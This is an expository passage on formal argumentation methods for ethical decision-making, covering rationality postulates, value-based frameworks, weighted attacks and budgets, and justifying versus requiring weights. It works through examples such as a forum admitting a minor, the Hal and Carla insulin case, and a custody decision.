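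If the designer takes the strict rules from classical logic, the explosion of conclusions can return in another form. In an example from Caminada, John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. Classical logic permits an inference from "sugar and no sugar" to "no rain". The program builds an argument from this inference that attacks the forecast, so it no longer accepts the forecast under grounded semantics. A forum with this fault could fail to reach a verdict on one applicant because of a dispute about another. Two further postulates, *non-interference* and *crash resistance*, rule out such effects between unrelated subjects.

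Satisfying all five postulates has been difficult. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, present a variant of ASPIC that does so under a form of preferred semantics, with preferences and undercuts, and without the ban that hampered Mary. The variant records which arguments jointly support each strict conclusion. If the program rejects the conclusion and accepts all its supporters but one, it must reject the remaining supporter, unless that one is stronger than some of the others. To their knowledge, no earlier system of this kind had met all five under such conditions. Designers therefore need to check which postulates their combination of attack rules and semantics satisfies, since a system can satisfy a postulate under grounded semantics but violate it under preferred semantics.

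### What the designer has already decided

The postulates only concern how the accepted conclusions fit together. A program can satisfy all of them whether it refuses every minor or admits every minor. The designer settles much of the moral content earlier, when writing the input.

The vocabulary limits what anyone can argue. In the forum encoding, "exposed" covers private messages, but no term covers harmful advice in public threads, so the program cannot construct an argument about such advice. The encoding also has no term for a trial membership, which might satisfy both principles. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which cannot discover a morally relevant value missing from the list it receives.

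A strict rule allows no exceptions. Caminada reports that some researchers think every rule has exceptions if one looks hard enough, and replies that a strict rule can be seen as a defeasible one whose exceptions lie outside the subject under discussion. For example, someone could get around a budget limit by stealing, but that is irrelevant in a meeting at work. This reply is sensible for budgets, but with moral rules the excluded exception may be exactly what somebody wants to argue for. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect its users, but also keep out the ambulance when one of those users has a heart attack. If the forum's designer writes "minor → ¬admit" with a strict arrow, and "minor" is an axiom, no argument can attack the refusal. The verdict is the same as if someone had left out the arrow from A to R in the hand-drawn graph, and to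 catch this a reviewer would have to notice a single character in a file of rules.

Transposition can also change what a strict rule does. Suppose an operator wants to require its staff to have a moderator on duty whenever a minor is admitted, and writes "admit, minor → moderator on duty". One transposed version is "minor, no moderator on duty → ¬admit". The operator meant the rule to support hiring moderators, but the program can now use it to argue for turning minors away when no moderator is on duty. The operator mistakenly wrote an obligation as if it were a fact about the world. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is designed to keep the two distinct.

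Facts encoded as axioms cannot be disputed. The forum encoding treats the applicant's age and the test results as certain, but the age check may have misread a document, and the tests may have used an old version of the software. An applicant who is really eighteen cannot raise that objection within the system. Making these statements ordinary premises would allow the objection but would create more conflicts for someone to resolve. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for any fact about a person that the person could correct.

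## Ranking values by audience

Once the block has failed its tests, the argument for admitting the applicant (A) and the argument for refusing (R) attack each other, and nothing in the graph or the rules behind it gives a reason to choose between them. In value-based argumentation, the designer labels each argument with the value it serves, and the people who must decide rank the values. Their ranking provides the reason to choose A or R.

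*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) takes the idea from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. He held that people can oppose each other over a decision because they differ over which rule applies or which ends matter, without having made "some error of logic or calculation". For Perelman, a speaker addresses an argument to an audience, and its success depends on that audience's values. Bench-Capon gives the example of a tax debate in which one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would work and have good effects, but they still disagree because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

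A value-based argumentation framework adds to Dung's arguments and attacks a set of values, a function that gives each argument exactly one value, and a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values. An attack can now fail:

An argument *x* defeats an argument *y* for an audience if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not rank the value of *y* above the value of *x*.

An attack therefore succeeds when both arguments serve the same value, or when the audience has no preference between their values. To find which arguments one audience accepts, a program deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's semantics to the rest.

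Bench-Capon gives factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value is wishful thinking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the philosopher John Searle's "direction of fit" to justify treating questions of fact differently from choices about how to act. Beliefs must fit the world, and there is only one world, so a question of fact has a right answer. When people act, they try to make the world fit their desires, and reasonable people can desire different things.

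### Two audiences for the forum

In the forum case, A serves inclusion and R serves protection. The claim that the block works (S) and the report that it failed (G) are both factual.

| Audience | Attack that fails | Accepted before the tests | Accepted with G on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion first | R on A | {S, A} | {G, A} |
| Protection first | A on R | {S, A} | {G, R} |

With G on file, S is out for both audiences. For the inclusion-first audience, A defeats R but R does not defeat A, so the software admits the applicant. For the protection-first audience, R defeats A but A does not defeat R, so the software refuses the applicant. Preferred semantics produced the same two sets of accepted arguments without values, but each audience now has a reason to choose one of them.

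Before the tests, even the protection-first audience admits the applicant, because S counts as a fact and so outranks every value. The label "truth" gives a doubtful claim the same force as a certain one. A designer can represent the doubt by adding the opposite claim, that the block does not work, and letting the two factual arguments attack each other. The protection-first audience then has one extension that supports admission and another that supports refusal, which represents the evidence more accurately.

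### What every audience accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, and *indefensible* if none does. Once G is added, it is objectively acceptable, A and R are only subjectively acceptable, and S is indefensible. Before the tests, A was objectively acceptable.

"Objectively" here means only that the argument survives every reordering of the listed values, given the arrows and labels that someone has already chosen. Within those limits, the notion is useful because it identifies conclusions that people can share without first agreeing on their values. Such conclusions can exist even where Dung's semantics accept nothing. Suppose that three arguments attack one another in a ring, *x* → *y* → *z* → *x*, and that *x* and *y* serve protection while *z* serves inclusion. Without values, the only preferred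 extension is empty. An inclusion-first audience accepts *z* because the attack from *y* fails. A protection-first audience accepts *x* because the attack from *z* fails. Since *x* then defeats *y*, this audience accepts *z* too.

If no cycle of attacks stays within a single value, every audience that ranks all the values without ties has exactly one preferred extension. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) calls an audience with such a ranking "specific". Every cycle then contains at least two values, so an argument with the lowest-ranked value in the cycle must attack one with a higher value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A graph without cycles has a single preferred extension, which the labelling procedure finds quickly.

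The forum case casts doubt on Bench-Capon's view that little is lost by excluding single-valued cycles, since such a cycle is a sure sign of flawed reasoning. Let P be the argument that the forum should admit the applicant because a teenager who is turned away may go to a site with no moderators. P serves protection, as R does, and the two attack each other. With G on file, the protection-first audience now has two extensions, {G, R} and {G, A, P}, and cannot choose between them by any ranking of protection against inclusion. The conflict arises because shielding a child from one danger may expose the child to another, not because anyone has reasoned badly.

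Checking whether some audience accepts an argument (subjective acceptance) or every audience does (objective acceptance) is harder than checking one audience, because *n* values have *n*! strict rankings. Five values have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete and deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete, the same classes as for the two acceptance questions under stable semantics. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, which covers 57 articles, Morgan and Wyner name complexity as the limitation researchers report most often. They cite a proof that subjective acceptance stays hard even when no value labels more than two arguments.

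In practice the number of values is often small, and two values require only two computations. Bench-Capon also offers a shortcut for tracing a line of attackers back from an argument, which is to stop when the line returns to a value it has already left. Each new value in the line must outrank the one before it to affect the outcome, so a line that returned to an earlier value would need that value to outrank itself, which no ranking allows.

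### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The best-known example in this literature comes from the legal theorist Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without it. Carla, also diabetic, has insulin at home but is away. Hal enters her house and uses her insulin. Coleman held that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal has no duty to pay even when he can.

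Bench-Capon arranges the dispute in a line:

poverty → compensation → ownership → necessity

The arguments "necessity" (Hal may take the insulin to save his life) and "poverty" (Hal need not pay) promote life. "Ownership" (taking it infringes Carla's rights) and "compensation" (it does not if he pays) promote property. "Poverty" attacks "compensation", which attacks "ownership", which attacks "necessity". Without values, "poverty" and "ownership" are accepted and the other two are rejected, so Hal may not take the insulin. If an audience ranks life first, "ownership" is still accepted, but its attack on "necessity" fails. If an audience ranks property first, the attack on "compensation" fails, and "compensation" defeats "ownership". "Necessity" is therefore objectively acceptable, meaning that both audiences accept it, but they disagree about whether Hal must pay.

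Bodanza (2021), in *Interacción de argumentos y valores*, found a fault in this result. Nothing attacks "poverty", so the property-first audience also accepts it and so concludes both that Hal must pay and that he need not. The audience's ranking stops the attack from succeeding but does not make the two conclusions compatible. The same problem arises in the forum case if the designer includes the default argument D, "refuse while a child's safety is in doubt", with a one-way attack on A. The inclusion-first audience then accepts {G, A, D}, which contains arguments for both admission and refusal and so violates direct consistency.

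Bodanza would add the missing arrows, so that "poverty" and "compensation" attack each other and each audience accepts only one of them. Bench-Capon drew the case elsewhere as a ring of three arguments. Bodanza admits that no objective standard shows which drawing is right, and therefore proposes asking people in experiments which arguments they see as conflicting.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon deal with the problem differently. They call an accepted argument *ineffective* if its attack has failed: the audience acknowledges the argument but does not act on it. If the operator admits the applicant, D remains accepted as a reason to take extra care, as an overridden duty would. Bodanza's arrows would remove D. But the semantics does not mark arguments as ineffective, so a program that only reads the extension will report a contradiction.

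### The case as a model of states and actions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2006), rebuilt the example so that the arguments come from a model of what each person can do. The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Because anyone with insulin is alive, each person has six possible states and the pair has 36. At the start, both are alive and only Carla has insulin, so there are four starting states, depending on who has money.

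Hal can take Carla's insulin, compensate her or do nothing, and Carla can buy more or do nothing. If both do nothing at the start, Hal dies. If Hal takes the insulin, Carla dies unless he compensates her or she buys more. When neither has money, one of them dies whatever Hal does.

The values are life and freedom, where freedom means having money to act with. Each value belongs to a person, so Hal's life (LH) and Carla's life (LC) are separate values, as are Hal's freedom (FH) and Carla's freedom (FC). Applying the practical reasoning scheme to the model gives thirteen arguments.

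| Argument | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die. | LH |
| A2 | If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, or she will die. | LC |
| A3 | Hal should take it and compensate her. | LC, FC |
| A5 | Hal should take it and Carla should buy more. | LC, FH |
| A7 | Carla should not buy more, because that would use up her money. | FC |
| A11 | If only Carla has money, Hal should not take it, because she would have to spend hers. | FC |
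| A12 | Hal should take it without compensating her, to keep his money. | FH |
| A13 | If Hal has no money, he should take it and Carla should buy more. | LC |
| A4, A6 | Carla has money. She has none. | truth |
| A9, A10 | Hal has money. He has none. | truth |
| A8 | Without money, Hal cannot compensate her. | truth |

The factual pairs, A4 with A6 and A9 with A10, are single-valued cycles, so the model has no unique answer until someone settles who has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that nobody ranks a person's freedom above the same person's life. They then compare five rankings from Hal's point of view, which have these results:

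| Hal's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: LH = LC > FH = FC | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it, paying or not |
| Self-interested: LH > LC > FH > FC | Take it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it without paying |
| Selfish: LH > FH > LC > FC | Take it | Take it | Take it without paying | Take it without paying |
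| Noble: LC > LH > FC > FH | Leave it | Take it | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
| Sacrificial: LC > FC > LH > FH | Leave it | Leave it | Take it only if he pays | Take it only if he pays |

Under four of the five rankings, Hal pays when only he has money. The selfish ranking is the exception, because it puts his money above Carla's life.

Hal does not know whether Carla has money, so he needs an act he can justify either way. If he has money, he can take the insulin and pay, which is required if Carla has none and acceptable if she has some. If he has none, no choice is certain to be right. Leaving the insulin in both cases would require him to rank Carla's money above his own life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think this is too much to demand, so they call taking the insulin "excusable". They call acts obligatory if the impartial ranking justifies them, praiseworthy if they need the noble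 ranking, and prudent but not permissible if only the selfish ranking justifies them.

They also consider four possible laws. If the law forbids taking the insulin without paying, Hal dies when only Carla has money, although she could have replaced her supply. If it permits taking the insulin but requires payment from those who can afford it, the outcome is as good as possible in every state, but Carla is favoured when both have money. None of the four is both even-handed and certain to produce the best available outcome. They conclude that choosing a law is a political decision about how far to trust people.

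The impartial verdict when neither has money is odd. Both lives have equal rank and one person must die, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that a legislator would be indifferent between the outcomes. Yet under the model, Hal should leave the insulin, because A2 attacks A1, A1 does not attack A2, and an attack between equal values succeeds. If A1 also attacked A2, the result would be a deadlock. Ranking the values reduces the influence of one-way attacks, but where values tie, whoever chooses which attacks to include still decides the outcome.

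### Where a ranking comes from

The method shows what follows from a ranking of values, but someone has to supply the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that in a persuasion dialogue, the ranking belongs to the person the speaker wants to persuade. In a joint deliberation, no party can impose a ranking, so the parties also have to find one they all accept. Researchers in law have derived rankings from precedents, reasoning that a court should reflect the prevailing values of its society. This approach does little to help a forum operator, because no body of earlier decisions shows how to rank inclusion against protection.

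Values can also be drawn from psychology. Several systems that Morgan and Wyner reviewed use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence, though many take only some of the ten and so lose the relations between them. Some evidence suggests that rankings of values can describe behaviour. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that rankings written for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life closely matched the offers and refusals that anthropologists had recorded in fifteen small societies. The field results were published in 2001 and the model in 2018, so the modellers already knew the results they had to match. Even a correct prediction made before the results were known would show only how people rank values, not how a forum ought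 to rank them.

A designer can also put the ranking inside the graph. Sanjay Modgil's extended frameworks allow an argument to attack an attack, so "protection matters more than inclusion here" becomes an argument that blocks the attack from A to R. People can then give reasons for the preference and dispute them. But the opposite preference is also an argument, and the two attack each other, so without a further reason to choose between them, the preferences are deadlocked too.

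### Context and amount

Morgan and Wyner note that it is unclear whether preferences should be fixed in advance and stay the same in every situation. A policy example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon gives reason to doubt that they should. A government that wants fewer road deaths can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate drivers, which costs money. With the ranking budget > life > freedom > compliance, the government installs cameras. If freedom moves above life, it does nothing. Budget comes first in both rankings because Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat it as a hard constraint. Few governments would say that money matters more than lives, and this one's ranking may mean only that it has no money left this year. It would be morally unacceptable to apply the same ranking to other decisions.

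A ranking also ignores how much of each value is at stake. An inclusion-first audience admits the applicant whether the block lets through one message in a million or every second one, and whether the applicant is desperate or mildly curious. A designer can address this by splitting a value, for example by ranking "protection from grave harm" above inclusion and "protection from nuisance" below it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of the Ultimatum Game similarly sorts offers into bands, such as more than half, exactly half and nothing. Splitting works when the boundaries are natural, but every split multiplies the possible rankings, and someone must decide where nuisance ends and grave harm begins. Numerical weights represent amounts more directly.

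### Several values in one argument

The original framework allows one value per argument, but A3 and A5 in the insulin case have two each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon can compare them because both include Carla's life, so only her freedom and Hal's need to be ranked. Most pairs of arguments are harder to compare. *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* generalises Bench-Capon's theory to arguments that promote several values, and any such theory needs a rule for comparing sets of values. Suppose that admission serves both inclusion and privacy, because the applicant can ask for help without telling anyone at home, and that an audience ranks protection above each of them. R wins if only the highest value on each side counts, but A may win if two lesser values can together outweigh a greater one. Both rules are compatible with the audience's ranking, so a designer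 who picks one makes a moral choice on the audience's behalf.

### Ordering whole cases

One reply to the problem of context is to rank cases instead of ranking values in the abstract. In *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, Verheij (2016) has the designer list cases and order them by preference. Each case is a consistent description of a situation and what to do in it, and the cases must be mutually incompatible. To draw a conclusion from some premises, a program picks the most preferred case that contains them. In Verheij's example, a driver who risks a collision should stop abruptly, but should brake carefully if another car is close behind.

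For the forum, a designer might write three cases, in descending order of preference:

1. minor, block works, admit
2. minor, block leaks, refuse
3. minor, block leaks, urgent need, admit

If the only premise is that the applicant is a minor, case 1 is the best match and the program admits the applicant. Adding the premise that the block leaks rules out case 1 and makes case 2 the best match, so the program refuses. If the need is also urgent, only case 3 contains all the premises, and the program again admits the applicant. Protection outweighs an ordinary need but not an urgent one, a result that no single ranking of the two values could produce.

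The drawback is that somebody has to write and order the cases, and the program draws no conclusion about a situation that matches none of them. The order also doesn't record the designer's reasons. A reviewer can see that the forum refuses when the block leaks, but not whether the designer put that case second out of concern for children or fear of lawsuits. Verheij leaves reasoning about the values themselves out of this model.

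### Deriving attacks from claims

Another reply is to derive some of the arrows, or attacks, from others by general principles. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) combines Bench-Capon's values with a framework by Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller, in which each argument's claim is a logical formula and its premises are left unspecified. One such principle is that an argument that attacks a claim also attacks any stronger claim that implies it. If an argument attacks "admit", for example, it also attacks "admit with full membership" without anyone having to draw the second arrow.

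Jeromela gives each argument one value and derives new attacks only against arguments that share the original target's value. An attack on "admit, for the sake of inclusion" therefore extends to "admit with full membership, for the sake of inclusion", but not to "admit with full membership, for the sake of privacy". This seems too narrow for arguments about action, because refusing an applicant is incompatible with giving them full membership for any reason.

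Jeromela also tried the method on a dilemma about a self-driving car in a tunnel. A drunk driver has swerved into the car's lane. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver die, and if it changes lanes, it kills a motorcyclist. Bench-Capon's framework handled the case, with consequentialism and deontology as the two values. An audience that puts consequentialism first accepts the argument for changing lanes, and one that puts deontology first accepts the argument against it. The semi-abstract version failed because Jeromela could not translate the claims into propositional logic, which cannot express "should" or generalise about people. The variable "kill" also changed meaning between arguments. In one argument, staying in the lane counted as killing the passenger, but in a reply to it, letting someone die was not murder. A program can derive attacks from claims only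 if the claims use words in the same sense, and part of this dispute was about what counts as killing.

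## Weighing reasons with numbers

A designer can make the verdict depend on quantities, such as how often the forum's block fails, by assigning numbers to the attacks between arguments, the facts behind the arguments, or the reasons for each option.

### A budget for ignoring attacks

*Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) gives every attack a positive number that measures how reluctant a reasoner should be to disregard it. In the paper's example, a family may buy a house because it is affordable and well located, or reject it because it has subsidence that would cost too much to fix. Dung's semantics treat the two arguments alike, since each attacks the other. Both arguments are strong by themselves, but most buyers would find the attack from subsidence much stronger, so the paper puts weights on attacks rather than on arguments.

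The reasoner then sets an *inconsistency budget* β, the maximum total weight of attacks they agree to ignore. A set of arguments is an extension within this budget if it is an ordinary extension of the graph that remains after deleting attacks with a combined weight of at most β. A budget of zero gives Dung's original theory.

Suppose that in the forum case, with the failed tests on file, the attack from R on A weighs 6, A on R weighs 4, S on R weighs 5 and G on S weighs 9. Grounded semantics gives these results:

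| Attacks ignored | Cost | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | {G} | None |
| A on R | 4 | {G, R} | Refuse |
| R on A | 6 | {G, A} | Admit |
| G on S | 9 | {G, S, A} | Admit |
| A on R, and R on A | 10 | {G, A, R} | Both |

Dunne and colleagues prefer solutions that need a smaller budget. Among the solutions that contain a verdict, refusal needs the smallest budget, which is 4. Under preferred semantics the budget would not help, because {G, A} and {G, R} are both already extensions with a budget of 0.

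Dunne and colleagues show that a large enough budget can leave any set of arguments, however contradictory, free of attackers. The fourth row of the table is more worrying, because there the reasoner uses the budget to disregard the failed tests. If a designer thought little of a single test and gave G's attack a weight of 3, the verdict requiring the smallest budget would be to admit the applicant by ignoring evidence of danger. Bench-Capon's rule that truth outranks every value prevents this. A designer who uses a budget could get the same protection by giving factual attacks weights that exceed it, with the same drawback for doubtful evidence.

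The sizes of the weights also matter, not only their order. Suppose one verdict requires ignoring two attacks, of weights 2 and 3, and another requires ignoring a single attack of weight 4. The second verdict requires ignoring less total weight, 4 rather than 5. If the 4 becomes a 6, the order of the three weights is unchanged, but the first verdict now requires ignoring less.

Dunne and colleagues suggest several sources for the weights, including votes for an attack, a logical measure of how far two arguments contradict each other, and a decision-maker's ranking. In their medical example, a doctor compares three diagnoses. The second diagnosis attacks the first with a weight of 2, because the patient strongly shows two of the second's three symptoms and only one of the first's three. The doctor can get that number from the patient's notes. But the treatments may also differ in cost and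 side effects, and the doctor can't work out how much those should matter by counting symptoms.

Budgets can also produce a stable extension where Dung's theory has none. Baldi and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of three arguments, in which *a* attacks *b* with weight 2, *b* attacks *c* with weight 1, and *c* attacks *a* with weight 4. With a budget of 3, they ignore the attacks from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, and mistakenly conclude that {*a*, *b*} is stable because it attacks *c*. The only attack left runs from *c* to *a*, so the stable extension is {*b*, *c*}. Ignoring only the attack from *a* to *b* would make {*a*, *b*} stable, and requires a budget of 2. The smallest budget that gives a stable extension is 1, which is enough to ignore the attack from *b* to *c* and make {*b*, *c*} stable.

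### The patient who refuses medication

Baldi and colleagues use the example of the care robot, whose patient refuses medication and would be at risk without it. They assign weights to the facts but not to the principles, because they do not want to decide in advance whether autonomy matters more than beneficence. The risk has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the refusal has a weight of 9, meaning that the patient is very reluctant. A separate program estimates the risk from a severity of 9 and a loss of mental capacity of 8. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the condition is severe" can be true to a degree.

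Each conclusion takes the smallest weight among the statements used to derive it. The principles have infinite weight, so they are never the smallest. The weights pass through the rules like this:

- "Give the medication" follows from beneficence and the risk, so it weighs 7.
- "Do not give it" follows from autonomy and the refusal, so it weighs 9.
- The breach of autonomy follows from giving the medication (7) and the refusal (9), so it weighs 7.
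- The breach of beneficence follows from withholding the medication (9) and the risk (7), so it also weighs 7.

The two breaches are the attacks between the principles. With a budget of zero, the program finds the same two stable extensions as it did without weights, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, it can ignore both attacks, and a third extension appears that keeps both principles. Dunne and colleagues would add the two weights and require a budget of 14. Baldi and colleagues count only the largest weight ignored, so a budget of 7 is enough to ignore ten attacks of weight 7.

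The robot cannot act on the third extension, which supports both giving the medication and withholding it. The budget does not help it choose between the other two, since both require a budget of zero. The advice comes from separately comparing the weights of the two actions. Withholding has a weight of 9 and giving has 7, so Baldi and colleagues say the system slightly recommends respecting the refusal. A human operator may overrule this recommendation. Baldi and colleagues stress that they want the system to disentangle ethical conflicts and leave people to resolve them.

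### An exchange rate between risk and refusal

Comparing 7 with 9 makes sense only if risk and refusal can be measured on a common scale. Let *k* be the number of points of risk that one point of refusal is worth. The robot should then respect the refusal if 9*k* is greater than 7, or *k* is greater than about 0.78. Baldi and colleagues compare the numbers directly, which sets *k* to 1. They put no weights on the principles, but their last step trades one against the other at a fixed rate.

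The rate depends on how someone happened to set the scales. If a clinic recorded refusals on a scale from 0 to 5, the same patient would score 4.5, and the system would recommend giving the medication. A designer could calibrate the scales so that equal numbers deserve equal concern, but would first have to decide how much danger justifies overriding a refusal of a given firmness, which is the moral question the two principles already raised.

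The weighted example has little room for error. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 70% there, but when they introduce the fuzzy system, they report 95% for a patient with the same severity and loss of capacity. With 95 for the risk and 90 for the refusal, the advice would be to give the medication.

In this encoding, the patient's loss of mental capacity raises the risk but does not affect the weight of the refusal. Many doctors would say it should lower that weight, because a confused refusal has less authority than a clear one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses the term *attenuator* for a fact that weakens a reason without being a reason itself. A designer could model this by lowering the refusal's weight as capacity falls, though someone would have to decide by how much.

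Weights on facts are more useful for comparisons along a single scale. If the patient's risk falls from 7 to 3 and the refusal stays as firm, the case for giving the medication weakens at any exchange rate, so a nurse could use that information without accepting that *k* is 1.

### Justifying and requiring

Even with a perfect scale, one number per reason may not be enough. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who could spend money on a restaurant meal or donate it to feed five hungry children. Many people think that enjoying the meal is reason enough to make eating out permissible. But it does very little to make eating out obligatory, even if the donation would feed only one child. The philosopher Chris Tucker, building on earlier work by Joshua Gert, gives each reason two weights. Its *justifying weight* is how much it does to make an option permissible, and its *requiring weight*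 is how much it does to make the alternatives impermissible. On the forum, the moderators' exhaustion might justify turning away new members, but it would hardly make admitting them wrong.

*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) translates Tucker's theory into an argumentation framework whose arguments are the options, and compares the options in pairs. J(*x*, *y*) is the total justifying weight of the reasons for *x* over *y*, and Q(*x*, *y*) is their total requiring weight.

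- Option *x* is permissible relative to *y* if J(*x*, *y*) ≥ Q(*y*, *x*).
- Option *x* is permissible overall if it is permissible relative to every alternative.
- Option *x* attacks *y* if Q(*x*, *y*) > J(*y*, *x*), so that *y* is impermissible relative to *x*.

Unlike A and R in the forum graph, options that exclude each other need not attack each other here. If nothing attacks either option, the agent may choose either one.

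Yu and colleagues illustrate the test with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, using Tucker's numbers. Someone has promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way there, sees a child in a burning building. The person can keep the promise, save the child but suffer severe burns, or stand and watch.

| Option *x* | Alternative *y* | J(*x*, *y*) | Q(*y*, *x*) | Is *x* permissible relative to *y*? |
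|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Watch | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Watch | Café | 0 | 25 | No |
| Café | Save | 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Save | Café | 100 | 25 | Yes |
| Save | Watch | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Watch | Save | 500 | 100 | Yes |

Going to the café attacks watching, and no other option is attacked. The person may therefore keep the promise or save the child, but may not stand and watch. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, so it can justify not attempting the rescue but cannot make the rescue wrong. If each reason had only one weight, the 500 would outweigh the 100 for the child's life, and the rescue would be forbidden. Avoiding the burns counts in favour of watching only when the alternative is the rescue, since someone who goes to the café avoids them too.

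### When the tournament agrees with Dung

Yu and colleagues prove that an option is permissible exactly when no other option attacks it. This result holds for any weights and follows almost directly from the definition of attack. Dung's semantics can give a different answer because they may accept an attacked argument if another argument defends it. Suppose *x* attacks *y* and *y* attacks *z*, with no other attacks. Grounded semantics accepts *z*, since *x* defends it, but *z* is impermissible because *y* attacks it.

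Their main equivalence theorem states when the two approaches must agree. There must be finitely many options, and the reasons must meet three conditions:

- *Reason independence:* an option has the same reasons in its favour whichever alternative it faces.
- *Weight independence:* each reason has the same two weights in every comparison.
- *Uniform type:* all the reasons have only justifying weight, or all have more justifying than requiring weight, or all have equal amounts of both.

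The framework then has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. This extension is not empty and contains exactly the permissible options.

Under the two independence conditions, each option *x* has fixed totals J(*x*) and Q(*x*), and *x* attacks *y* if Q(*x*) > J(*y*). The condition on types ensures that J(*y*) ≥ Q(*y*). If *x* attacks *y* and *y* attacks *z*, then Q(*x*) > J(*y*) ≥ Q(*y*) > J(*z*), so *x* also attacks *z*. Attacks therefore cannot form a cycle, and every attacked option has at least one attacker that nothing attacks. No other option can defend it against that attacker.

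These are demanding conditions. The café case already breaks reason independence, because avoiding the burns supports watching against one alternative and not the other.

### The custody decision

Yu and colleagues apply the method to a judge's decision about where a child will live after a divorce. The law requires the judge to secure the child's best interests and leaves the weighing to the judge's discretion. Yu and colleagues claim only that this weighing has the same structure as in Tucker's ethics, not that Tucker's ethics governs the law. They chose the numbers for illustration.

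At first the judge can give custody only to the father or the mother. The child has a stronger emotional bond with the father, and the mother lives in a better school district. When one parent asks for shared custody, that becomes a third option, supported by the parents' cooperation.

| Reason | Favours | Over | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Father | Mother | 7 | 3 |
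| Bond | Father | Shared | 5 | 3 |
| School | Mother | Father | 6 | 2 |
| School | Mother | Shared | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | Shared | Father | 1 | 4 |
| Cooperation | Shared | Mother | 1 | 4 |

Custody with either parent is permissible relative to custody with the other, since 7 ≥ 2 and 6 ≥ 3. Both are also permissible relative to shared custody, since 5 ≥ 4. Shared custody is impermissible because it fails the comparisons with custody with the father (1 < 3) and with the mother (1 < 2).

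The judge still has two permissible options but can choose only one. Yu and colleagues add a second stage, which compares the margins, J(*x*, *y*) − Q(*y*, *x*), by which the options pass the test. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

The example does not meet the conditions of the equivalence theorem. The bond's justifying weight is 7 against the mother and 5 against shared custody. Cooperation has more requiring weight than justifying weight, while the other reasons have less requiring weight than justifying weight. Grounded semantics still accepts the two permissible options, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

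The outcome is sensitive to the numbers. Changing only the justifying weight of cooperation, against both rivals, gives these results:

| Justifying weight of cooperation | Permissible options | Choice by margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Father, mother | Father |
| 2 | Father, mother | Father |
| 3 | Father, mother, shared | Father |
| 4 | Father, mother, shared | Tie between father and shared |
| 5 | Father, mother, shared | Shared |

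Raising the justifying weight from 1 to 3 makes shared custody permissible, and raising it to 5 makes shared custody the decision. If the justifying weight stays at 1 but the requiring weight rises from 4 to 6, every option becomes impermissible, because 5 < 6 for each parent and shared custody still fails. The judge would then have to choose an option that the model forbids.

The family is the same in these versions, and it is hard to see what evidence could show a judge that the right weight is 1 and not 3. The original entry for cooperation is also odd, because it gives the parents' cooperation four times as much weight in ruling out sole custody as in making shared custody acceptable. Plenty of judges would say that cooperation makes shared custody acceptable without making sole custody wrong. Three reasons and three options already need twelve numbers. With both independence conditions,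 six would be enough, but the judge could no longer say that the child's bond with the father matters less when the alternative is shared custody.

Some philosophers doubt that the two columns measure anything. In *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, Berker argues that a reason's weight cannot be defined by the overall status towards which it pushes an act, and that theories combining the two weights into verdicts lead to wildly implausible conclusions about particular cases. Tucker defends the distinction by arguing that theories with a single weight run into paradoxes, such as the one about the burning building. The dispute is unresolved, but a court could still use the two columns to record its policy. The numbers would then have only the authority of whoever adopted the policy.

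### Values without a common measure

A more general objection to all these methods is that the values being weighed may have no common measure. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*, and if protection and inclusion are incommensurable, no pair of numbers could be the right one to enter. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher uses cases of "insensitivity to sweetening" to support the claim that some moral values are incommensurable. In these cases, a small bonus for one option does not make a hard decision any easier.

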